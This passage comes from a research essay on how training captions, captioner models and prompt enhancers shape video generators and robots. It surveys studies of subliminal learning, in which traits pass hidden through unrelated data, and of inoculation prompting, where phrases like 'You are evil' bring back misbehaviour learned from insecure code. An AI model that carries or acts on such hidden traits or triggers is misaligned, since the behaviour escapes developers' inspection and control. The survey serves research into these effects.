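The distinction matters less once a robot acts on the video. 1X (2026), which makes a humanoid household robot called NEO, describes a system in which a video generator takes an instruction and a picture from the robot's camera and makes about five seconds of video showing NEO carrying out the task. A second model then works out which movements would produce that video, and the robot performs them. The company reports that what NEO does generally matches the generated video, and that NEO almost never succeeds at the task when the video is bad.

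To train this system, the team adapted a large video model with 900 hours of first-person human footage and 70 hours of robot footage. Much of the first-person footage came with only brief task descriptions, so a VLM expanded them into detailed captions. When the model was trained without the expanded captions, human reviewers accepted fewer of its videos on all three test sets. In real trials of scrubbing a dish, only the version trained with both the expanded captions and the first-person footage succeeded, and the others misinterpreted the instruction. Each version had only 30 attempts per task and the trials were not blind, but the results suggest that captions can affect a robot's physical actions.

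The experiment doesn't involve norms, but it shows where one could matter. Suppose a captioner calls worn toys "junk" and new ones "toys", and most of the clips captioned "junk" show a hand dropping something into a bin. If the generator is then told to "clear the junk off the table", it might show NEO throwing away a child's old bear, and NEO would do it. The generator would only be predicting what usually follows the word "junk", but the owner would lose the bear just as if the generator had judged it worthless.

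This can happen only if the loaded word reaches the generator, either from the user or from a model that rewrites instructions, and the training clips pair that word with a particular way of treating things. The robot must also be physically able to carry out that treatment, and the video must not have been checked first. In January 2026, NEO's own training data consisted almost entirely of picking things up and putting them down, so the range of possible harm was small. It would be larger for a robot that moves among people whom captions might describe as "customers" or "loiterers".

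A VLM's norms can reach a robot more directly through selection than through captions. When 1X generated eight videos for pulling out a tissue and executed the best, success rose from 30% to 45%. The company notes that a VLM could choose the video. Such a VLM would favour some plans over others for every instruction, loaded or not, which is much closer to approval than anything captions teach. Filtering has a similar effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed clips of robots failing at their tasks in *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, so the attempts their generator learned to imitate were mostly successful.

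### Subliminal learning

In the cases described so far, anyone could in principle find the norm by reading enough captions. Language models can also pass on preferences that no reader would find in the text. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from teacher-written data that does not mention the trait.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The researchers used a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student picked the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In these experiments, the trait transferred when teacher and student were copies of the same base model and largely failed to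 transfer otherwise.

A short calculation suggests why the base model matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student start from. Giving the teacher its trait moves its weights a distance $\varepsilon$ in some direction $\Delta$ of length 1, to $\theta_T=\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$. If training on the teacher's numbers then moves the student by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

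$$\lVert\theta_0+\delta-\theta_T\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_0-\theta_T\rVert^2=\lVert\delta\rVert^2-2\varepsilon\,\delta^{\top}\Delta$$

If $\delta$ points even slightly in the direction $\Delta$, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. Imitating the teacher's numbers tends to push the student that way, because the teacher's changed weights produced those numbers. The student then acquires some of everything that lies in that direction, including the fondness for owls. A model with different starting weights stores its knowledge differently, so a similar step need not make it fonder of owls.

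Later experiments suggest that transfer can happen without a shared base model, but is usually much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with small language models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. The table shows how often a student trained on number sequences favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much in those cases.

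| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control (%) | Median increase among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

Results for larger models are mixed. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same data did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. The effect can be unreliable even between copies of one model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026)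 used system prompts like the one about owls and found meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

Captions are ordinary prose, so the experiment by Gisler and colleagues is a closer analogy than experiments with number sequences. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Accurate captions are similar, since the clip fixes the content and the captioner chooses the words. Training another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases made it prefer the chosen animal more often than a control did, by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The effect was under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls.

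The paraphrases transmitted the preference even when they contradicted it. When a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences insulting them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Checking captions for accuracy would therefore not catch this kind of signal. Gisler and colleagues tested only one model, which served as both teacher and student, but Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through natural-language text. Text can convey a preference through its meaning more easily than numbers can, so part of that transfer may not be hidden in the strict sense.

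### A text encoder trained on numbers

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden preference can reach pictures. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, which is also the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image 2.1. With system prompts, they made teacher models prefer a certain animal, colour, pattern or art style, and had each teacher write 100,000 number sequences. They trained student models on these numbers alone, then replaced Qwen-Image's text encoder with a student and left the image network unchanged.

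| Teacher's favourite | Prompt to Qwen-Image | Change in images showing it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 |
| Cats | "My favorite animal." | +5.7 |
| Owls | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 |
| Leopards | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 |
| Colours | Nine prompts, such as "A rose." | +0.6 |
| Art styles | 16 scenes, such as "A garden." | +0.8 |
| Patterns | 16 scenes | −1.6 |

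The animal effects are modest and the estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 14.6 for the 8.9 points. But the effect was specific, because the cat students produced a larger share of cats and not of lions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links the phenomenon to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The cat effect does not seem to depend on LoRA, since students also produced more cats when all their weights were trained.

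Amjith and colleagues found that much of the change in a student amounts to adding the same small vector to every word of a prompt. This explains why preferences for animals show up in pictures but preferences for colours don't. In Qwen-Image, the choice of animal depends on the whole prompt, so a small change to every word can make "a cute creature" more likely to be a cat. The colour of a dress depends almost entirely on the vector for "dress", which the addition doesn't change enough to alter the colour. An encoder can therefore have a hidden preference that doesn't appear in any picture.

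The result most relevant to norms is that students of cat-hating teachers also produced more cats than the original encoder did. On prompts about a loved animal, the increase was 7.8 points, compared with 16.5 for students of cat-loving teachers. On prompts about a hated animal, it was 15.1 points, compared with 25.2. The teachers mainly passed on the topic of cats rather than a judgement about them. If a captioner's aversion to violence spread in the same way, the generator might produce slightly more violence, though that is a long extrapolation from cats.

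Some of the judgement remained. In one version of an analysis that looked for the words best matching each student's weight changes, "disgusting" ranked first for all 19 students of hating teachers. The researchers used only still images and tested only simple preferences, so they leave social biases as a question for future work.

### Preferences and wording between VLMs

Developers often train one VLM on another's output, so a captioner can be a student too. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) studied what can pass between VLMs this way. They trained a teacher to pick a certain animal whenever it had a choice of pictures. The teacher then counted the coloured shapes in other pictures and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. They trained a student from the same base model on those pictures and numbers, and a control student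 on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

In the strongest case, Qwen2.5-VL-3B with pandas, the student picked the panda from six animals 40.4% of the time, while the control picked it 30.5% of the time. The teacher in that case always wrote its most likely number, and when it sampled its numbers at random instead, the difference for pandas shrank to 1.6 points. Results for facial features such as beards and headwear are more relevant to the concerns about people, but they were weaker. All five estimates were positive, between 1.3 and 3.5 points, but most were compatible with no effect.

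The students also picked up some of the teacher's wording. Hatami and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, removed the animal names, and measured how many words each explanation shared with the teacher's. When all three models had chosen the same picture, the overlap score was 14.5 for the biased student and 8.8 for the control. A captioner trained on the output of a VLM from the same base model might similarly inherit phrases that appear nowhere in its training data. Ordinary text analysis could find those phrases, since they would show up in its captions.

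### Why captioning a training set is different

Neither study trained a generator on captions. Amjith and colleagues changed the encoder before attaching it to the generator, and Hatami and colleagues trained no generator. Examining each part of a text-to-video system separately can show whether the hidden route exists in practice.

Subliminal learning is unlikely to pass a captioner's preferences to the network that generates the video. In subliminal learning, a student model is trained to produce the teacher's text, whereas the video network takes the text as input and is trained to predict video. It also usually shares no starting weights with the captioner. If a captioner's preference for cats changed the phrasing of all its captions in the same way, the change would cancel out in prompts that shared that phrasing. The preference could change what a phrase produces only if its effect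 on the captions varied with the clip, and it would then work like any other framing.

A frozen text encoder can't learn from captions, because its weights don't change during training. Any preferences it has came from its earlier training. Some generators pair a captioner with an encoder from the same family, but others lack even that link. According to Chen and colleagues, the video generator Wan 2.1 uses the UMT5 encoder, while its captioner is built on a Qwen language model.

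The prompt enhancer fits the conditions much better. It is a language model, and some developers train it to write like the captioner. If both came from the same base model, the enhancer would be in the same position as the student in the paraphrase experiment. It could then add cats, or whatever else the captioner favoured, to vague requests, and the generator would draw them. Nobody has tested this, although a test would take far less computing than training a generator.

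A direct test of captions would need two generators trained on the same clips, one with captions from an ordinary captioner and the other with captions from a copy that has a hidden preference. Every mention of the preferred thing would be removed from the copy's captions. The theory predicts little or no difference between the two generators, at least if their encoder is frozen.

### One model that captions and generates

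The prediction is less reassuring for some newer models that both describe pictures and make them. BAGEL, an open model of this kind, has one set of weights for understanding and another for generation. In its ordinary training, the understanding part supplies information to the generating part, but the generating part learns only from errors in the picture.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision*, used a model's understanding part to help train its generating part. They fed the generating part's half-finished representation of a picture into the understanding part, which then captioned it. They kept the understanding part frozen, so errors in predicting the caption could change only the generating part. After 5,000 training steps, BAGEL's score on one test of prompt following rose from 84.0 to 86.1, and its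 scores on two others also improved.

This method trains the generating part to help produce the words of a caption. If the captions call new kitchens "beautiful", it learns to represent new kitchens in a way that makes the word easier to predict. That is still not approval, but it removes one of the main differences from subliminal learning. The other difference is that the teacher and student have different starting weights, and it would disappear if a developer had a copy of the same model caption the training data. Liu and colleagues used other captioning models, because the system could otherwise hide the prompt in the picture and copy it back. They did not look for inherited preferences.

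## Choosing captions to shape a generator

A developer could choose captions to give users more control over a generator or to change its defaults. For example, training on captions that name camera moves lets users ask for a slow pan. It is more ambitious to change a default, for example by making the generator show women in half its videos of doctors when the prompt doesn't mention gender. There is good evidence that captions can add control, but much less that they can set defaults reliably.

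### What would count as success

Changing a generator through its captions is useful only if the change holds for ordinary prompts, persists through later fine-tuning and does little harm to prompt following. An experiment on unsafe images shows how easily a study could go wrong by checking only some of these conditions. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with between 0% and 9.6% unsafe pictures, keeping the captioning method the same. A safety classifier flagged 16.6% of the images from the generator trained on the cleanest dataset and 26.4% of those from the one trained on the most contaminated dataset.

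TheSafety difference between versions came entirely from the 9,000 test prompts meant to provoke unsafe pictures. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, every version produced about 1% unsafe images, so a study using only those would have found no effect. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on a small set of attractive pictures that four classifiers had all judged safe. The cleanest version's unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points, to 25.3%, and its safety advantage over the most contaminated version shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality or prompt following.

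### Training and instructing the captioner

Developers have the most direct control when they train the captioner on examples they have chosen. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), Cen, Li and colleagues first worked for a year with more than 100 filmmakers, game designers and other professionals to write a specification for video captions. It covers subjects, scenes, motion, spatial layout and camera work, and defines hundreds of terms. For instance, "bird's-eye view" means looking straight down, not just from high up. The specification excludes opinions, such as calling a scene "inspiring", because annotators disagree about them.

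For each of about 4,000 videos, a trained annotator labelled details that are easy to miss, and a model drafted a caption from the labels. The annotator then wrote a critique and the model revised the draft, repeating these steps until the caption was accurate. The team trained Qwen3-VL on the drafts, critiques and final captions, then used it to recaption a large collection of films, commercials and games. They fine-tuned the video generator Wan on the recaptioned videos. Sample videos show Wan following prompts of up to 400 words, with finer control over lenses, focus and camera movement.

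This is a deliberate change to a video generator, but it mainly adds control. It helps someone who types "a rack focus from the cup to the window" but may make no noticeable difference for a prompt like "a cup by a window". ByteDance's report *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes a similar approach, training a captioner on manual annotations of actions, camera movement, appearance and style.

Instructions and schemas require fewer resources than training. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two image generators on captions that always gave the subject, setting, aesthetics and camera in that order, and separately on randomly shuffled captions. The fixed order consistently produced images that matched their text better. If the order works like other descriptive habits, this advantage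 should shrink for prompts that use a different order.

A single line in a captioning schema can also affect how a generator depicts people, even if its writer was thinking only about detail. *Beyond the Golden Data* prompts the VLM to "include age, ethnicity, hair" and clothing details for the subject. *Cosmos 3* (2026), the report on a family of world models, describes an image schema with optional extra fields for human subjects. If every caption of a bride states her ethnicity, the captions don't define what the generator should produce for "a bride" alone. The same is true of "a doctor" if every caption states a gender.

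### Varying the captions on purpose

Image generators sometimes reproduce training pictures, and reducing this copying is the clearest success in changing a generator's output through captions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 prompts from real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that about 1.2% of the results closely resembled a picture in the part of the training set they searched. They suggest that a very specific caption can act as a key to one picture. Giving the picture many captions should then make each caption less likely to reproduce it.

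To test this, they fine-tuned the generator on 10,000 LAION images. One version always used the original caption, and another drew at random from the original and 20 machine-written alternatives. They measured how similar each generated image was to its closest training image and reported the 95th percentile, because the concern with copying is the worst cases. Scores above 0.5 suggest at least partial copying.

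| Training set | Original caption only | Original plus 20 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| No added duplicates | 0.638 | 0.420 |
| Duplicated images and captions | 0.663 | 0.470 |

Image quality and prompt following changed little. However, the test reused the training captions as prompts, which makes copying more likely than with ordinary prompts, and nobody fine-tuned the models again. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) builds on this work by making the captions more general.

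Varied captions can also do harm. Brack and colleagues had InternVL2 write captions from 20 viewpoints, including those of a photographer, a detective, a mechanic, a psychologist and a child. They told it to use metaphor and symbolism when writing as a poet, and scientific classifications when writing as a biologist. For each image, the model first selected suitable viewpoints, so that a biologist wouldn't describe a picture without any nature in it. It then wrote at least three captions of different lengths from each viewpoint.

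The persona captions varied widely in style, but the generator trained on them followed prompts much less well than the one trained on random-length captions without personas. It scored 0.631 on GenAI-Bench, according to the supplement by Brack and colleagues, about midway between that generator and the one trained on alt-text. This is surprising because the persona captions contained many words that people often use in prompts, such as "cinematic" and "vivid".

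The researchers don't establish a cause. One possibility is that a poet's metaphors act like false statements. If a caption calls a motorway at night "a river of light", the generator gets a misleading example of "river". The viewpoints also leave out different things, so no detail is mentioned consistently. Adding "described by a poet" to the relevant captions might help the generator keep the styles apart, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't measure whether any viewpoint changed the mood or content of the pictures, so it shows a downside of this kind of variety but doesn't establish that the variety can steer a generator.

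### Making one phrase even

Suppose a developer has 1,000 clips of doctors, 700 of them men, and wants the prompt "a doctor" to produce men and women equally often. The captioner could write "a doctor" for 90% of the women and 38.6% of the men, which is 270 of each, and "a medical worker" for everyone else. An ideal generator would then show 50% men for "a doctor". But the remaining clips show 430 men and 30 women, so "a medical worker" would produce about 93% men. The imbalance has moved to another phrase, and 70% of the clips still show men.

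Guidance causes a further problem. The captioner uses "a doctor" 3/7 as often for men as for women, while men outnumber women 7 to 3. These two factors cancel out only at a guidance weight of 1. By the idealised formula used earlier, the odds of a man at weight $w$ are

$$\frac{7}{3}\left(\frac{3}{7}\right)^{w}$$

At a weight of 3, "a doctor" would show only 16% men. The developer could compensate by writing "a doctor" for about 68% of the men instead, but the phrase would then be even only at that weight:

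| Guidance weight | Men for "a doctor", captions balanced for weight 1 | Men for "a doctor", captions balanced for weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 64% |
| 3 | 16% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 24% |

Real samplers won't match these numbers exactly, but measured gender ratios do drift with guidance, so the problem is real.

A better use of the same clips is to caption the remaining 430 men "a male doctor" and the remaining 30 women "a female doctor". The imbalance is then in phrases that state a gender, where it does no harm. The output for "a doctor" would still depend on the guidance weight, and the generator would have only 30 training examples labelled "a female doctor".

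A generator balanced on one phrase may also still be skewed on others. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) tested image generators that other researchers had debiased and that looked balanced on hand-picked prompts. An automatic search found natural-sounding prompts that raised the share of men to as much as 76% in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Those models were not debiased through captions, but a caption method that balanced "a doctor" could easily fail on "a doctor after a long shift". Brack and colleagues likewise conclude that developers cannot reliably predict or control the gender ratio from the images or the captions alone.

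### Labels for quality and motion

Instead of changing how captions describe a clip, developers can add a label that users may request or avoid. Let $s$ be the label and $q(s\mid x,c)$ the probability that clip $x$ with caption $c$ receives it. An ideal generator then learns

$$p(x\mid c,s)=p(x\mid c)\,\frac{q(s\mid x,c)}{q(s\mid c)}$$

The label therefore selects among clips that already fit the caption. All the clips stay in the training set, including poor ones that can still teach the generator what things look like.

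In an early example, *Human Preference Score* (2023) added "Weird image." to the start of captions for pictures that a preference model had rated badly. The phrase was then used as a negative prompt during generation, so guidance pushed the output away from it. *Open-Sora* (2024) trained its video generator on captions that ended with text such as "aesthetic score: 5.5, motion score: 10, camera motion: pan left". Users can change these values in their prompts.

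In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller test on still images. They scored about 16 million training images with seven automatic measures of qualities such as beauty, human preference and match with the text, and gave the scores to a small generator as a separate input alongside the caption. When generating images, they set the score inputs high and used guidance to move away from low scores.

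| Training | Scores requested | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions, no labels | None | 52 | 5.18 |
| Aesthetic label only | Highest | 33 | 6.65 |
| Original captions, seven labels | All highest | 57 | 6.28 |
| Half machine-written captions, no labels | None | 57 | 4.96 |
| Half machine-written captions, seven labels | All highest | 68 | 6.28 |
| Half machine-written captions, seven labels | Aesthetic score lowered to 0.625 of the maximum, others highest | 75 | 5.24 |

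Among the models without extra selection, the generator with only the aesthetic label made the best-looking pictures, but it followed prompts far worse than the unlabelled version. The last two rows come from a single trained model, so the seven-point gain in GenEval came entirely from asking for less attractive pictures. A developer who had trained only on attractive pictures could not offer this choice between appearance and prompt-following afterwards.

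When a captioner calls some kitchens "beautiful", its aesthetic standard becomes part of the ordinary description. A numerical label keeps that standard separate, so users can more easily see it and reduce its effect. They still can't choose what counts as beautiful, because the labels follow the aesthetic judge's standard.

### Labels for unwanted content

Labels can also change what a generator shows by default. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 demonstration clips showed fighting. Suppose a classifier finds 160 of them and the developer adds "Contains violence." to their captions. Only 40 of the 840 clips captioned just "a demonstration" then show fighting, so an ideal generator would show fighting about 5% of the time for that prompt, compared with 20% without the labels. Deleting the 160 clips would give the same 5%, but the labelled generator can still show a fight when someone asks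 for it, which is useful to a filmmaker and also to someone making false news footage.

The main evidence for this method comes from language models. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker before it based on the score. After training, they started generation with the "good" marker. Average toxicity was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training, and performance on other tasks was comparable. Labelling throughout training also worked better than adding labels only in later fine-tuning.

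Later work extends the idea in ways that only partly suit video. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting a warning tag throughout unsafe passages. When the trained model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations in which the model predicts the tag. A video generator can learn from such a tag, but it takes text as input and doesn't predict it, so this search has no direct equivalent. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares starting such measures at different points in training. One such measure is rewriting harmful passages to keep useful facts but present the material as risky. This changes the text a language model learns to produce, whereas rewriting a caption doesn't change the video it describes.

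Prompts can also still bring out behaviour that was labelled in training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure computer code, with an instruction in the training examples that described the assistant as malicious. Training on such code can normally make a model misbehave more widely. With the instruction present during training, the models rarely did so by default, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and even "You write secure code" sometimes triggered it. Another 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to give playful, brief answers while asking it to be brief. Afterwards, the model was almost as playful as a normally trained one but had picked up almost none of the brevity.

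If video labels work similarly, a generator could seem safe when given plain prompts but still produce the unwanted footage when a prompt resembles the label or even just shares a word with it. Developers of a closed service can block some of these prompts, but once they release the weights, anyone can use the label.

It is also unclear how long such a default would last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models trained on favourable text about AI stayed better aligned than others after identical further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference comparisons. This is encouraging, but no one has published a comparable test for caption labels. Fine-tuning a video generator on fight videos without such labels in their captions would directly reteach it that a plain caption can describe a violent video.

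### Steering through the prompt enhancer

An enhancer that adds a gender to requests for a doctor can set the default without retraining the generator. A rule that adds "female" to half of these requests and "male" to the rest would also work for "a medical worker", and guidance would reinforce the gender stated in each prompt instead of skewing the overall ratio. In their work on structured prompts, Chen and colleagues trained a prompt writer in three stages while keeping the image generator fixed, so developers can work on the two separately.

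Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, show how strongly an enhancer can affect pictures when nobody has chosen its defaults carefully. They submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, both without a location and for 31 combinations of language and place, and compared how the systems rewrote them. The rewrites for the United States were closest to those with no location. For Switzerland and the Nordic countries, at least one of the ten most distinctive added words appeared in 77% to 96% of rewrites, whatever the topic. The systems added snow and birches to prompts for Finland, even those about politics, and pyramids to prompts for Egypt.

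The researchers tested whether the rewriting affected the pictures by giving the original and rewritten prompts for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States to two open image generators that have no enhancer. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures, with kangaroos and outback scenery for Australia and cobblestones and pubs for the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception, because the generators added bindis and dhotis even when given the original prompts. This is strong evidence that changing only the enhancer changes the output, although the experiment used only still images and rewrites from one system.

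Telling an enhancer to avoid bias is not enough to correct it. The instruction described earlier made Sora depict nurses as women even more often. In a more targeted method from Park and colleagues, the language model first considers what stereotypes its usual instruction might introduce for a particular request, then rewrites the instruction. A developer could also specify exact gender proportions for prompts that leave gender open, but would have to exclude prompts whose context settles it, such as a scene in a historical men's monastery.

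### Who should choose

The best argument for choosing captions deliberately is that developers can't avoid choosing. A captioner must either mention a bride's ethnicity or omit it, and a prompt enhancer that expands "a living room" has to put something in the room. If the developer doesn't decide, the result depends on the choices of whoever trained the VLM, or on patterns in web text that nobody selected. If the developer writes down a policy, people can at least criticise it.

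This argument justifies making choices openly, but it doesn't justify every choice. Influence through captions is also hard to see. Urman and colleagues report that people using the web versions of commercial image systems typically can't see the rewritten prompt or turn rewriting off. Training captions are even harder to see. If the prompt "a doctor" produces equal numbers of men and women, a user can't tell whether the footage was balanced, the captioner used the phrase selectively or the enhancer added a gender. Developers could show users the rewritten prompt and publish their captioning instructions, as the *VidaForge* team did. These disclosures would help researchers more than ordinary users, few of whom would read captioning instructions, so the option to turn rewriting off also matters.

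People also disagree about what the defaults should be, such as whether the results for "a doctor" should match the current workforce, the population or the training footage. Urman and colleagues deliberately don't say what a good picture of Finland would contain, and argue that the people whose cultures are being shown should help decide. Labels and precise descriptions can reduce the conflict by letting users choose for themselves, but the generator must still show something when the user chooses nothing, and Finns won't all agree on what that should be.

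Another objection is that an intervention that seems to work could make developers careless. The evidence supports this worry. Friedrich and colleagues filtered out every image that a classifier flagged, but their generator still produced unsafe pictures, probably because it could combine harmless elements into harmful scenes. Better captions can't prevent that either. Developers can test with hostile and unusual prompts, but passing such a test only rules out the failures that the testers thought to look for.

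On balance, developers have a good case for captions that are more accurate, keep plain words meaningful and give users labels they can adjust. Captioning men and women as "a doctor" at different rates is much harder to defend, because it makes one phrase look fair by distorting another and stops working when the guidance weight changes. If developers want a particular ratio, they should set it in the enhancer, where they can disclose and correct it.

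### The missing experiment

No published study has trained two video generators on the same clips with captions that differ only in one norm. Such an experiment could use dance clips, half slow and half fast. In one set of captions, "beautiful" would describe 60% of the slow dances and 20% of the fast ones. The other set would reverse those rates. Both sets would contain the word equally often and otherwise be identical, so any difference between the generators beyond random variation would come from which dances had "beautiful" in their captions.

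Researchers could measure speed directly from the movement in the videos, without relying on a VLM's judgement. With a guidance weight of 1, the formula predicts these results:

| User's prompt | Enhancer | Slow, if captions favour slow dances | Slow, if captions favour fast dances |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a beautiful dance" | None | 75% | 25% |
| "a dance" | None | 33% | 67% |
| "a dance" | Adds "beautiful" as often as the captions do (40%) | 50% | 50% |
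| "a dance" | Always adds "beautiful" | 75% | 25% |
| "a beautiful horse" or "a horse" | None | Same as the other generator | Same as the other generator |

The horse prompts would test whether a preference spreads to new subjects. Captions of horses would be the same in both sets, so the formula gives no reason for the generators to differ. If "a beautiful horse" produced slower motion in the first generator than in the second, the link between beauty and slowness would have spread to horses. If "a horse" also produced slower motion, the first generator would be favouring slowness even without the word "beautiful", which would be evidence of a norm in the stronger sense.

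The researchers should also try related words such as "lovely", full training captions, and prompts that ask for a beautiful fast dance. They should repeat everything at the default guidance weight and run a standard test of prompt following. They should then fine-tune both generators on the same new clips with captions that contain no praise, and measure again. With 2,000 videos per prompt from each generator, a difference between them would have a sampling margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This margin doesn't include variation between training runs, so each set of captions needs at least two runs.

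The tools for this already exist. *VidaForge* records which clips it selected and the model, prompt and schema behind each annotation, so researchers can caption the same footage again. Cost is the larger obstacle. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) puts the cost of training a commercial-level video generator at $200,000, so four comparable runs would cost about $800,000. *Motif-Video 2B* describes a smaller model that still needed up to 100,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Researchers could save money by starting all four runs from the same partly trained generator, as Brack and colleagues did for images. But that generator would already have learned something about which dances people call beautiful, so a weak result might only mean that it hadn't trained on the new captions long enough to change what it learned from the old ones.
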